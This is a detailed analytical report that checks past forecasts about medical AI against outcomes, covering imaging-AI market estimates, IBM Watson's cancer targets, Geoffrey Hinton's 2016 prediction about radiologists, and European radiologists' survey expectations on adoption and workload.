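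Other sources also repeat forecasts like this one, which can make a single forecast look like several. In June 2017, *Where Artificial Intelligence Will Pay Off Most in Health Care* (Leaf, 2017) reported a projection from a new report by the consulting firm Accenture of 40% annual growth, from around $600 million in 2014 to $6.6 billion in 2021. Those are Frost & Sullivan's figures from eighteen months earlier, rounded, so the Accenture projection was almost certainly the same forecast and not a second opinion.

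### Whether estimates of past revenue can serve as truth

Both figures in every overshoot ratio for Signify come from the firm itself. Signify plainly hasn't adjusted its account of the past much to flatter its forecasts, since by its own later numbers the 2018 forecast was far too high. If it has done so at all, the true ratio is higher than 2.8. The true ratio is also higher if vendors exaggerate the sales figures they give Signify. If Signify missed some vendors altogether, its estimate of the market would be too low and the ratio too high.

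Revisions to past sales figures are a bigger worry. In 2022 Signify put 2021 sales at more than $400 million. In 2023 it described the $576 million for 2022 as an increase of more than $75 million "compared to Signify Research's 2021 report". The wording is loose, but it most naturally means that 2021 sales were about $500 million, a quarter more than the firm had published a year before. Growth in 2022 was therefore about 44% using the earlier figure for 2021, or about 15% using the later one. Parekh's 2020 forecast that growth would peak at 44% in 2022 matches the first rate but is about three times the second.

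The 2020 figure also differs between sources. Signify described a rise of more than $60 million to just over $400 million in 2021, which implies about $340 million for 2020. *Bullish forecast for medical imaging AI market growth*, a summary of the same forecast by the law firm Reed Smith, gives $375 million.

If sales were at least $726 million in 2023 and $749 million in 2024, they grew by at most about 3%, in a market that Signify had expected to grow by 21% a year. Either sales nearly stopped growing or the analysts also quietly lowered their estimate for 2023. If sales really rose by 17.7% in 2024, they were about $636 million in 2023, and the overshoot ratio of the 2018 forecast was 3.1.

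Errors of this size are too small to explain why the 2018 and 2020 forecasts were too high. Raising the 2023 and 2024 figures by a quarter would still leave ratios of about 2.2 and 1.6. The errors matter much more for the later forecasts, where a ratio of 1.3 or 1.4 could come largely from a revision.

Other firms' market estimates differ from Signify's by far more than Signify's own estimates differ from each other. For 2023, when Signify counted just over $700 million, Research and Markets lists a report that puts the market at $2.6 billion. By that measure, the 2018 forecast of $2 billion was too low. For 2024, MarketsandMarkets' *Global AI in Medical Imaging Market Set to Surge* (2025) gives about $1.5 billion, a report sold through GII Research gives $2.25 billion, and The Business Research Company's *AI In Medical Imaging Global Market Report 2025* gives $2.8 billion.

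Differences in definition must explain some of this. MarketsandMarkets published its $1.5 billion figure five days after its own *Radiology AI Market worth $2.27 billion by 2030 with 24.5% CAGR* (2025), which put "radiology AI" at $0.61 billion for the same year. The broader market is two and a half times as large, even though radiology accounts for most medical imaging. Some of the higher totals may include AI built into scanners, or services sold with the software.

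Carelessness also explains some of the errors in these forecasts. Precedence Research's *AI in Medical Imaging Market Size* (2026) forecasts in its headline a market of nearly $22.97 trillion by 2035, presumably a typo for billion.

Signify's series is the best of these for scoring forecasts. The firm describes its method, which combines interviews with sales data from leading vendors, and has kept roughly the same scope since 2018. Its totals are also more consistent with the low use recorded in insurance claims, though claims miss too much to be conclusive. A market forecast is best checked against a later revenue figure from the same firm, using the same definition, because mixing firms can change the ratio of forecast to actual revenue more than the forecaster's error did.

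### Who buys the forecasts

Signify lists its clients as technology vendors, healthcare providers, insurers, management consultants and investors. Frost & Sullivan describes its customers as large corporations, new businesses, governments and investors, and promises to help them with "growth opportunities". The report on GII Research's site costs from $3,939 for one reader to $6,969 for a whole company. The headline number is usually free, though, because it advertises the rest of the report.

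Some buyers of market forecasts benefit from large numbers. A start-up raising money can show investors a forecast of a $2 billion market, and a consultant can use it to persuade a client that the subject is urgent. Other buyers lose money when a forecast is too high. A vendor that hires salespeople for a $2 billion market and finds a $700 million one may not renew its subscription. Forecasters therefore have reasons both to inflate their numbers and to be accurate. The incentive to inflate is probably strongest for free headline figures, which readers seldom check later.

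Signify has commercial ties to the industry it measures. For example, the AI vendor ConcertAI hosts a Signify white paper on its website, Thompson's *From Ecosystem to Insight* (2025), about how AI can improve clinical workflows. But Signify has also published a good deal that is unfavorable to its vendor clients. It has cut its growth forecast in each report since 2022, from 26.7% a year to 25%, 21% and 17.7%, and its estimates of past sales are well below most of its rivals'.

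AuntMinnie's *Signify Research’s medical imaging predictions for 2024* forecast that 15 AI vendors would be bought or leave the market that year. AuntMinnie's *Top 5 predictions for the imaging IT and AI markets in 2025*, by Signify's Amy Thompson, reported that most vendors had survived and new ones were still arriving, and again forecast consolidation. Without a published count of departures, it is unclear whether 15 was too many. Still, a firm that was only promoting its clients would be unlikely to make such a prediction. A shared habit of expecting obstacles to clear quickly seems to explain Signify's high sales forecasts at least as well as a wish to please customers does.

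### Vendors' forecasts of their own sales

Vendors know things about their own sales that analysts don't, such as which contracts they have signed. In 2024 Thompson and Baker reported that a few AI vendors expected to become profitable in 2024 or 2025. Early in 2025 Thompson wrote that only "a small handful" could claim to be breaking even. The two statements are compatible, but they don't show how many of the vendors that expected a profit were breaking even. A year later, Umar Ahmed of Signify told Radiology Business that for many hospitals "the ROI just doesn't make sense" unless the benefits reached beyond the radiology department.

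A more exact vendor forecast has not yet come due. In November 2026 Rad AI, which sells software for writing radiology reports, announced that its reporting products were projected to reach 20% of the US radiology market, or more than 80 million scans and other exams a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). The projection covers hospitals and radiology groups that have already chosen Rad AI, so it should be easier to get right than a forecast of the whole market. Still, some of these customers may install the software late or only in some departments. The forecast can be checked against the number of exams radiologists report with the software in a year. If that were 50 million when the forecast fell due, the overshoot ratio would be 1.6.

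## Two public predictions followed to their outcome: IBM on Watson and Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

Two much more famous predictions came from people closer to the technology than Signify's analysts, who watched the medical AI market from outside. IBM's executives, who were selling the Watson software, predicted how many cancer patients it would reach. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most modern AI, said that software would soon do better than radiologists and that people should stop training new ones. Hinton worked at Google, which was moving into medical AI, but he had no radiology product of his own to sell, so his stake was much smaller than IBM's. IBM met some of its targets, and Hinton was more nearly right about AI than about radiologists, although people usually remember both predictions as complete failures.

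### Watson at MD Anderson

Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then adapted it for medicine. Its main cancer products were Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for a patient, and Watson for Genomics, which looked for drugs suited to the mutations in a tumour. From 2015 to 2018 IBM spent almost $5 billion buying health companies to supply Watson with data and expertise, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Low (2018) reposted as *For IBM, the Right Watson Strategy Is Far From Elementary*.

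MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, was one of the first partners. In October 2013 it announced that it "is using" Watson in its mission to eradicate cancer (MD Anderson, 2013). The tool was still a prototype, which the hospital expected to help doctors plan treatment, recognise side effects and match patients to clinical trials, starting with leukaemia. A month later, in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (MD Anderson, 2013), the hospital said that its doctors would "soon" use the tool and that it hoped to bring the tool to all its clinics.

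The tool never got beyond pilot tests. Ars Technica, describing the University of Texas's audit, reported that the hospital had paid about $39 million to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PwC by September 2016, when IBM ended its support. Staff told the auditors that the tool had reached almost 90% accuracy in a pilot on lung cancer. But the hospital had changed its medical records software, and nobody had updated the tool to work with the new system or refreshed its data on drugs and trials. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) puts the total spending at $62.1 million and reports that the hospital had bypassed the university's purchasing rules.

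IBM said the technology was not to blame for the failure. According to MM+M, a trade magazine, the company told Forbes that the tool agreed with experts 90% of the time and "could have been deployed". But Lynda Chin, the doctor who led the project, told the medical news site STAT that doctors' abbreviations, errors and writing styles had made it very hard for Watson to read patients' records. She said the bigger obstacle was that no single hospital had enough patients of each kind for the software to learn which treatments worked best for whom. Her account appeared in a September 2017 investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Chin had reasons to blame the technology, since the auditors had criticised how she ran the project, but a 90% score in one pilot doesn't show that Watson had overcome either problem.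 The project probably failed because of Watson's limitations as well as problems with deployment.

### IBM's dated targets

The MD Anderson forecast was only for "soon", so it has no lateness ratio. Between 2015 and 2017, IBM did give dates for several other claims.

In May 2015, IBM announced a partnership on Watson for Genomics with 14 cancer centres. According to HealthExec's *Cancer institutes partner with IBM Watson to accelerate personalized treatment*, the company said this would let clinicians use Watson with a much broader set of patients by the end of that year. In August 2018, the Journal contacted 11 of the centres, and none was using the system clinically.

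In June 2016 IBM (2016) and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said Watson for Genomics would help doctors treat 10,000 veterans with cancer over two years. Two years later the VA's *VA and IBM Watson Health Extend Partnership to Support Veterans With Cancer* (2018) gave the total as more than 2,700. Muoio's *VA, IBM Watson Health extend precision cancer partnership to help veterans* reported that Michael Kelley, the VA's head of oncology, admitted the target had been a bit ambitious. The target was almost 30 times the number of patients the VA could previously serve. If that comparison covered the same length of time, the programme still reached about eight times as many as before. IBM provided the service for free, so price cannot explain the shortfall.

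The third target was the number of patients. In June 2017 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said Watson would affect 20,000 cancer patients by the end of the year (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*). A year later IBM told Fortune that its cancer products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, almost double the total at the end of 2017 (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). That implies slightly more than 42,000 patients at the end of 2017, over twice Rometty's forecast.

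In September 2017, when doctors had trained Watson on seven kinds of cancer, IBM's executives told STAT that it would advise on 12 by the end of the year. By July 2018 it covered 13, so IBM met this target either on time or up to seven months late.

| Forecast made | What IBM forecast | Date due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Wider use of Watson for Genomics at 14 cancer centres | End of 2015 | No clinical use at the 11 centres contacted in August 2018 | Lateness ratio at least 5 |
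| June 2016 | 10,000 veterans helped | June 2018 | About 2,700 | Overshoot ratio 3.7 |
| June 2017 | 20,000 cancer patients affected | End of 2017 | About 42,000 by IBM's count | Overshoot ratio 0.5 |
| September 2017 | Advice on 12 cancers | End of 2017 | 13 cancers by July 2018 | Met, perhaps late |

IBM could largely meet the target for cancer types through its own work and that of the doctors training the system. The two genomics targets depended on doctors at other institutions changing how they worked, and IBM missed both by a wide margin.

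The patient target looks much worse if it counts only patients whose treatment Watson changed. IBM's senior vice president John Kelly told the Journal that Watson had "touched" the 84,000 patients, but that its advice had changed the treatment of only 2% to 10% of them, or about 1,680 to 8,400 people. If the same range held at the end of 2017, Watson had changed the treatment of 840 to 4,200 patients by then, and the overshoot ratio was between 5 and 24. Rometty's word, "impact", could mean either touching patients or changing their treatment.

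Other claims were too vague to score. In a 2015 television interview quoted in Business Insider's *Ginni Rometty is now referring to IBM's super smart computer Watson*, Rometty said Watson had started to roll out in Southeast Asia "to a million patients". Three years later IBM's worldwide total was a twelfth of that, although she may have meant a million people who would eventually have access. In Fox Business' *Artificial intelligence will propel the world forward*, she said over 100,000 patients had been treated. That interview seems to date from January 2018, because the $17 billion of cloud revenue she mentions matches IBM's results for 2017. If so, the chief executive's figure for patients treated by then was more than twice the company's own.

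The claim about 80% of cancers changed the most. At the World Economic Forum in January 2017, Rometty said Watson would work out the causes of 80% of the world's cancers before the end of the year, according to *An Insight, An Idea with Ginni Rometty* (Kuo, 2017). In June, the English text of IBM's *ASCO 2017 : Des cliniciens présentent de nouvelles preuves* (2017) said only that Watson for Oncology would cover 80% of cancer types, while the French text said 80% of cases. Later that month, Rometty told CNBC that Watson would be able to diagnose and treat "80 percent of what causes 80 percent of the cancer". The executives who spoke to STAT meant that it would offer treatment advice for 12 common cancers that together make up 80% of cases, which was a modest and achievable goal. Watson for Oncology wasn't built to find the causes of most cancers, which would have been a historic medical discovery.

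### How good Watson's advice was

IBM's main evidence for Watson for Oncology was how often it agreed with doctors. A June 2017 IBM release reported agreement of 96% for lung cancer, 93% for rectal cancer and 81% for colon cancer at an Indian hospital, 83% across several cancers in Thailand, and 73% for high-risk colon cancer in South Korea. Agreement was about 33% in an unpublished Danish study that STAT described, and the Danish hospital decided not to buy the system.

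Most of this variation probably came from differences in medical practice. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology on the treatments they preferred for each type of patient, not on which patients survived, so a high score mostly meant that local doctors treated cancer as they did. The Danish doctors complained that the system relied too heavily on American studies.

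Because Watson usually agreed with doctors, hospitals also had little reason to pay $200 to $1,000 per patient for it. Manipal Hospitals in India first used Watson for every cancer patient, but cut back to the hardest 30% or so after finding that it usually agreed with the doctors. One of its oncologists told the Journal that the advice influenced care in 9% of those cases, which is less than 3% of all its cancer patients. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, doctors said Watson rarely changed a treatment but had helped to attract patients. The most convincing use STAT found was at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The advice was probably most useful there, but those doctors were also the least able to notice when it was wrong.

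In July 2018, as Morris recounts, STAT reported on internal IBM documents, then about two years old, that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson. No patients had come to harm. The documents attributed the errors to training on invented cases instead of real patients. IBM replied that the report was out of date and that the company had since released 11 software updates. According to Healthcare Dive, several IBM employees had also told a senior IBM doctor that the product was "very limited". By then nobody had published research showing that Watson improved patients' outcomes, and IBM had not run a clinical trial.

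Watson's capability was real but much narrower than Rometty described. The number of customers grew quickly, from 48 organisations in June 2017 to 230 hospitals in July 2018, though in September 2017 only two of the hospitals using Watson for Oncology were American. IBM doesn't seem to have set a dated target for hospitals. Watson's effect on treatment was small, and its effect on survival is unknown.

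In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price. The sale is consistent with a failed forecast, but it is weaker evidence than the patient numbers. Companies sell divisions for many reasons, and much of what IBM sold was data businesses it had bought from others, not the cancer software.

### What Hinton predicted

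Hinton made his prediction on stage at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016. The fullest version of his words is in a New Republic essay by a trainee radiologist. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that "it might be 10 years" and that there were already plenty of radiologists. He concluded that people should stop training new ones immediately.

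The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the two eminent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected, and that the argument seemed compelling at the time. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his prescription that radiologist training should stop. Hinton was an expert on the prediction, but the prescription also depended on what radiologists do all day, how many scans patients would need, and what the law allowed.

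Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad even if his prediction was right. After medical school, an American radiologist does a preliminary year, four years of specialist training and usually one or two more in a subspecialty. A doctor who began this in 2016 would have finished in 2022 or 2023, so stopping in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2022. If AI took the full ten years that Hinton allowed, hospitals would have lost about four years of new radiologists before the software was ready, or between 4,000 and 5,000 people at the current size of the training programmes.

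Later accounts have exaggerated Hinton's prediction. Knowable Magazine says he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, and an AuntMinnie news item says he predicted AI that could do everything radiologists can. He actually said AI would do "better than radiologists" within five years, or possibly ten.

### Has software become better than radiologists?

Whether Hinton's prediction came true depends on the task. For single findings, it came true early, when CheXNet outperformed radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 2017, one year into his five-year forecast. Knowable Magazine concluded in 2026 that Hinton was right to expect machines to match or exceed radiologists' performance, and described tools that interpret some images as well as trained radiologists or sometimes better.

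The prediction was wrong at five years for a radiologist's whole reading list. Gans, drawing on Mousa's essay, notes that most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, so covering even a modest part of a day's work would mean switching between dozens of them. It is harder to say whether the prediction was also wrong at ten years, in 2026, because general AI models have improved very quickly and results for products that each look for one condition can't settle it. The best test would give a single system and a group of radiologists the same unselected run of a hospital's scans.

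A program that is better on average also doesn't make radiologists unnecessary, because people and machines make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a program that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans when radiologists find 90%. If the radiologists caught half of the nodules the program missed, the two together would find 97.5%. That benefit is hard to get in practice, since the radiologist has to recognise the few cases in which a usually reliable program is wrong. In one study the magazine describes, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them a wrong answer.

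Hinton has revised the forecast twice. According to The New Republic, in 2023 he expected software to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, between 2033 and 2038. If that is right, his 2016 forecast will have taken 17 to 22 years to come true, which is 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as his ten-year estimate and 3.4 to 4.4 times as long as his five-year one.

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to do most image interpretation, with radiologists becoming far more efficient. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* summarises the interview.

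It's plausible that Hinton meant only image analysis, since deep learning had begun to do that well. But this makes his advice to stop training radiologists harder to defend, because the advice follows only if reading images is nearly all of their job, and according to Mousa, diagnosis takes about a third of their time. The claim to have been right about direction can't be scored, because a prediction that AI will get better at reading scans can't turn out to be late if it has no date.

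### Radiologists' jobs, pay and training

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimated in an interview that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). This is not an official count, but other evidence is consistent with it. In May 2026 a radiology recruitment site listed 7,469 open jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

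Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the medical website Medscape. Gans, quoting Mousa, gives $520,000 for the same year, 48% more than in 2015. The two figures probably come from successive editions of the same survey, because $520,000 plus 9% is about $567,000. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so most of the 48% was inflation, but pay still grew faster than prices.

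American programmes in diagnostic radiology also offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The 2016 prediction may still have done some harm. The trainee who wrote in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of it, and others worry that such predictions could make the shortage worse.

One reason for the shortage is that there are more scans to read. Radiologists' caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and more people have insurance. AI may have added to the work by making scans cheaper and faster to produce. Hinton did not account for this growth when he said there were already plenty of radiologists.

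### Why job counts are a weak test of AI

Radiologist employment could stay high even if AI read every scan perfectly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the US, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so a hospital would still need a radiologist to sign the reports. It is also unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a cancer.

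Limits on the supply of radiologists have a similar effect. The government restricts how many training places Medicare pays for, and nobody can become a radiologist without a training place. When a profession has more work than it can handle, AI could take over much of it before anyone lost a job. A fall in demand would first reduce pay and vacancies.

Pay and vacancies are therefore a better test than the number of radiologists, and they show strong demand. This is good evidence against Hinton's advice, which assumed that the world would soon need few new radiologists. For a student who gave up radiology in 2016, it does not matter whether the law or the software's limits kept demand strong. But the pay figures are nearly useless for judging how capable AI is, because the rules protect radiologists from good software as well as bad.

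The legal explanation can also be overstated, since regulators may keep a doctor in charge partly because companies haven't yet shown that their software is safe on its own. The FDA's stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor are partly a test of capability. Separating the effect of the law from that of the software's limits would take evidence from places where the law lets software report some scans alone.

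Gans compares radiologists to the canaries that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. A live canary is good evidence that the air is safe, though a dead one might have died of something else. Radiology seemed unusually exposed to AI, so in his view its good health should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere. But the comparison works only if other workers are in a similar position. Radiologists have a legal monopoly on signing reports, and programmers, translators and most office workers have no comparable protection. Radiology's good health is therefore much better evidence about other licensed professions than about these jobs.

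Some people forecast this outcome better than Hinton did. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and two fellow economists discussed his statement and listed five roles that would remain for people in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. Langlotz said nearly a decade ago that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. Both forecasts look sound, but neither included a date or a number, and Gans looked up his forecast only after learning the outcome.

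### What two famous cases can show

Neither case helps much in estimating how often insiders are wrong, because both are well known because they were wrong. Suppose insiders' forecasts fail badly either 10% or 60% of the time, and both rates seem equally likely. If a forecast picked at random had failed badly, the chance that the higher rate is correct would rise to 86%. If someone picked the forecast because it failed, the chance would stay at 50%, since they would have found a failure at either rate.

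Adding IBM's other targets doesn't solve the problem, since forecasts about one family of products are nearly a single test. Counting them does correct the popular memory of Watson, which leaves out the two targets IBM met.

Hinton had much less to gain than IBM, yet his prediction was also far too early, so having a product to sell can't be the only reason forecasters are too optimistic. Both he and IBM assumed too quickly that success at a well-defined task, such as a quiz show or a set of labelled images, would carry over to a hospital. IBM discovered its mistake by trying Watson in hospitals. Hinton's mistake was easier to avoid, since anyone who had asked radiologists how they spent their working day could have questioned his advice in 2016.

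## Clinicians' expectations checked by later surveys

Radiologists know how they spend their working day, which Hinton ignored in his advice, and many have a say in what their departments buy. If ignorance of hospitals were the main cause of bad forecasts about medical AI, radiologists should have forecast better than Hinton.

The European Society of Radiology (ESR) surveyed its members about AI in 2018, 2022 and 2024. Few organisations ask about expectations and then, years later, about experience. A quick comparison suggests that members accurately predicted their use of AI but overestimated its benefits. Both conclusions need qualifying because of who answered and how the society worded its questions.

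### Three surveys of one society

*Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey from November and December 2018 that asked members what they expected AI to do over the next five to ten years. About half of the respondents worked in university or teaching hospitals. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from early 2022 that asked mainly about experience with certified products. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from early 2024 that repeated 15 of the 2018 questions and added 13 new ones.

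| | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members invited | 24,000 | 27,700 | 28,000 |
| Completed surveys | 675 | 690 | 572 |
| Response rate | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Respondents who were qualified radiologists | 94% | all | 61% |
| Using AI in practice (2022: had experience of it) | 20.4% | 40.0% | 47.9% |
| Planning to use AI (2022: intending to acquire a tool) | 30.4% | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Expecting less reporting work | 37.9% | – | 32.2% |
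| Expecting more reporting work | 36.7% | – | 47.2% |
| Expecting more jobs | 32.3% | – | 20.1% |
| Expecting fewer jobs | 23.3% | – | 28.3% |

The share of qualified radiologists in the sample fell in 2024 because the society now included radiographers, who operate the scanners. Trainee radiologists also made up a larger share than in 2018.

### Planned and reported use

In 2018, 20.4% of respondents used AI and another 30.4% planned to, a total of 50.8%. In 2024, 47.9% used it, so the overshoot ratio was 1.06. Chance alone could produce a gap that small between two samples of this size.

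The match is less impressive than it looks, because the society didn't ask members when they planned to start, so we can't tell whether the forecast was on time. Measured against the 40% figure for 2022, the same plans have an overshoot ratio of about 1.3. The share planning to use AI also barely fell between 2018 and 2024, so new planners had largely replaced those who had started.

Reported use rose by about eight percentage points in the two years after the 2022 survey, although the answers had seemed to point to a slowdown. Only 92 of the 690 respondents (13.3%) had said they intended to acquire a certified AI tool, while 363 said they didn't and 235 skipped the question. Those 92 people's plans alone could account for the rise if most of them were not yet users.

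The 2022 question was also a poor guide to future use because it asked about acquiring a tool. A radiologist who doesn't plan to buy anything may still start using a program that the hospital has bought. Existing users also make some of the purchases, and those purchases add products but no new users. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, a survey of 114 German radiologists in 2020 and 2021, 46% already used AI and 35% planned to invest in it, and users were more likely to plan this than non-users.

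American radiologists gave a clearer timetable in an American College of Radiology survey, which received 1,861 responses in April and May 2020. Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* reports that 493 respondents used AI, which the college gave as 33.5%. That percentage is right only if about 1,470 people answered the question. As a share of all responses, it is 26%. About 20% of non-users planned to buy AI within one to five years, and 72% had no plans to. If all those planning to buy had done so, between 41% and 47% of radiologists would have been using AI by spring 2025. The college doesn't seem to have published a later survey that could check this.

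An earlier set of plans had a date that can be checked, and adoption fell short of them. In December 2017 the market research firm Reaction Data polled 133 people, nearly half of them directors of radiology departments. AuntMinnie's *Interest surges in AI for radiology* reported that about one in four hospital departments already used machine learning and that most hospitals and imaging centres planned to use it before 2020. If the respondents were mostly American, the college's survey a few months after that deadline gives an overshoot ratio of at least 1.5. The true ratio may be lower, because a department counts as a user if one of its radiologists uses AI. But some of the college's respondents probably counted the old mammography software as AI, which would make the true ratio higher.

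### Who answers a survey about AI

The ESR's surveys had response rates of 2% to 3%, so their figures describe people interested enough in AI to fill in a questionnaire about it. Becker and colleagues write that their data cannot show the true share of European radiologists using AI, and Zanardo and colleagues make a similar point about theirs.

This bias affects the comparison of plans with later use less than it affects either figure alone. Suppose that, in both 2018 and 2024, members who used AI or planned to were twice as likely to answer as other members. The true figures would be about 34% using or planning to use AI in 2018 and 38% using it in 2024. Both are far below the published numbers, but the overshoot ratio would be 0.9, which is close to 1. If the bias existed only in 2024, the ratio would be 1.3.

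A Dutch study shows that this kind of response bias can grow when a survey is repeated. For *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*, van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2023) sent a questionnaire each spring from 2020 to 2022 to one contact person per hospital organisation. The share of respondents using AI rose from 33% to 70%, but the number of replies fell from 43 to 33, and the researchers noticed that hospitals without AI were dropping out. As a share of all 69 Dutch hospital organisations, confirmed users rose only from 20% to 33%. The 33% is a minimum, because some hospitals that didn't reply may also have adopted AI.

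The Dutch answers also show that wanting to adopt AI is a poor predictor of buying it. In 2021, 31 of the 36 respondents wanted their department to adopt AI, but only 13 knew of a budget for it. A year later, the number of confirmed users had risen by four.

The share of ESR respondents who were neither radiologists nor trainee radiologists also rose, from about 1% in 2018 to 135 of 572 in 2024. If none of the 135 used AI, the rate of AI use among radiologists and trainees was 63%, and if all of them did, it was 32%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than the usual margin of error.

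Other surveys suggest that 48% is plausible, if perhaps a little high. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (2025) describes a poll by a British company that reads scans remotely, in which 57% of 708 radiologists in 50 countries did not use AI routinely. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian surveys, cites a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy, in which about 36% used AI daily, 39% didn't, and 25% were uncertain.

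The best check on adoption is the annual census by the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), the professional body for British radiologists, because the head of every radiology department in the UK completes it, which rules out self-selection. *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 69% of departments used AI in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Like the American hospital surveys, these figures don't show how many doctors use AI.

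### Expected and reported workload

Becker and colleagues wrote that 51% of respondents in 2018 had expected AI to reduce their reporting work, but that percentage excludes the 171 people who expected no effect. Of all 675 respondents, 256 (38%) expected less work and 248 (37%) expected more.

In 2022, 42 (23%) of the 185 respondents who had used AI to help interpret images in practice said it had reduced the workload of medical staff. The correct 2018 figure to compare with this is 38%, which is 1.7 times as high. Using the 51% instead makes radiologists look more than twice as hopeful as they should have been. Even the 1.7 ratio is doubtful, because members in 2018 were predicting radiologists' total workload five to ten years ahead, a period that didn't begin until late 2023.

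The 23% also depends on the form of the question, which allowed only yes or no. The 111 respondents who used AI to decide which scans to read first could choose from three answers. Of these, 23% found it very helpful for reducing workload, 62% moderately helpful and 14% not helpful at all. The two questions may cover different tools, but a yes-or-no question probably misses many small savings.

The later and more complete British census, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, found that 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly three quarters saw no change. In the college's *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*, 6% of departments with any AI reported less work and 37% reported more. The college asked about AI in general in 2024 and about each use separately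 in 2025, so this change may explain part of the improvement.

As a group, the European radiologists surveyed in 2018 were not especially hopeful about workload. Those who expected AI to affect it split almost evenly between more work and less, as did the British departments that reported an effect in 2025. The radiologists' larger mistake was overestimating how often AI would affect workload at all. In 2018, 75% of respondents expected an effect, but only 28% of the British departments using AI for interpretation reported one in 2025, a ratio of 2.7. The quarter of respondents who expected no effect were closest to the typical department's experience. In the 2024 census, 44% of departments reported some effect, which would put the ratio at 1.7.

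These ratios are rough because only 8% of the 2018 respondents came from Britain, some departments had only just installed their tools, and the ten-year forecasts run until 2028.

The effect is small partly because a radiologist who uses AI to interpret a scan usually still has to read the scan. A radiologist quoted in the 2025 census said that AI slowed down reports on acute strokes, because the software was often wrong and the report then had to explain why. Faster scanning can also create work. Among departments using AI to acquire images, more reported a heavier workload than a lighter one.

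AI saves more time when it takes over a slow manual task. Before radiotherapy, doctors outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan, and software can now draft those outlines for them to check. In the college's parallel census of cancer centres, 76% of centres using AI for this said it reduced their workload. The highest figure for any use in radiology was 24%, for drafting reports, but only 11% of radiology departments used AI that way.

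Some radiology groups also report clear gains. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin*, Antonopoulos describes a network of 20 centres where 91% of radiologists had used AI tools and turnaround time for knee MRI scans fell by 16%. Quicker results help patients but don't necessarily reduce radiologists' workload, since a program that reorders the queue can speed up urgent cases without shortening radiologists' working hours.

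### How expectations had changed by 2024

By 2024, ESR members had become more pessimistic about workload. The share expecting more reporting work rose from 37% to 47%, while the share expecting less fell from 38% to 32%. The change in the mix of respondents is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the share among radiologists and trainees had stayed at 37%, about 80% of the other 135 respondents would have had to expect more work to bring the total to 47%.

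The share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 32% to 20%, and the share expecting it to cut them rose from 23% to 28%. The fall is too large to attribute to chance, but the rise is not. Among people who used AI, 24% expected more jobs, compared with 17% of non-users, though that difference could be chance. Radiologist employment is as weak a test of the 2018 job forecasts as it is of Hinton's prediction.

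These answers suggest that radiologists adjusted their expectations as evidence came in. Their shift towards expecting more work matches what British departments reported later in 2024.

### When radiologists expected change

Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues (2021), in *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists*, asked radiologists and trainees in 54 countries when AI would noticeably change their field. They collected the answers between April and July 2019, so "within five years" meant by mid-2024. About 35% of respondents chose that answer, 49% chose five to ten years and 14% chose a longer period.

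Whether the 35% were right depends on what counts as a noticeable change. If adoption is enough, they would be right and most of their colleagues too cautious, since 69% of British radiology departments used AI by 2024. If the change had to affect workload, they were too early for a typical department, because more than half of the departments using AI had noticed no effect on workload. Nearly half of all respondents expected AI to replace part of radiologists' work in the longer term, but that forecast has no date.

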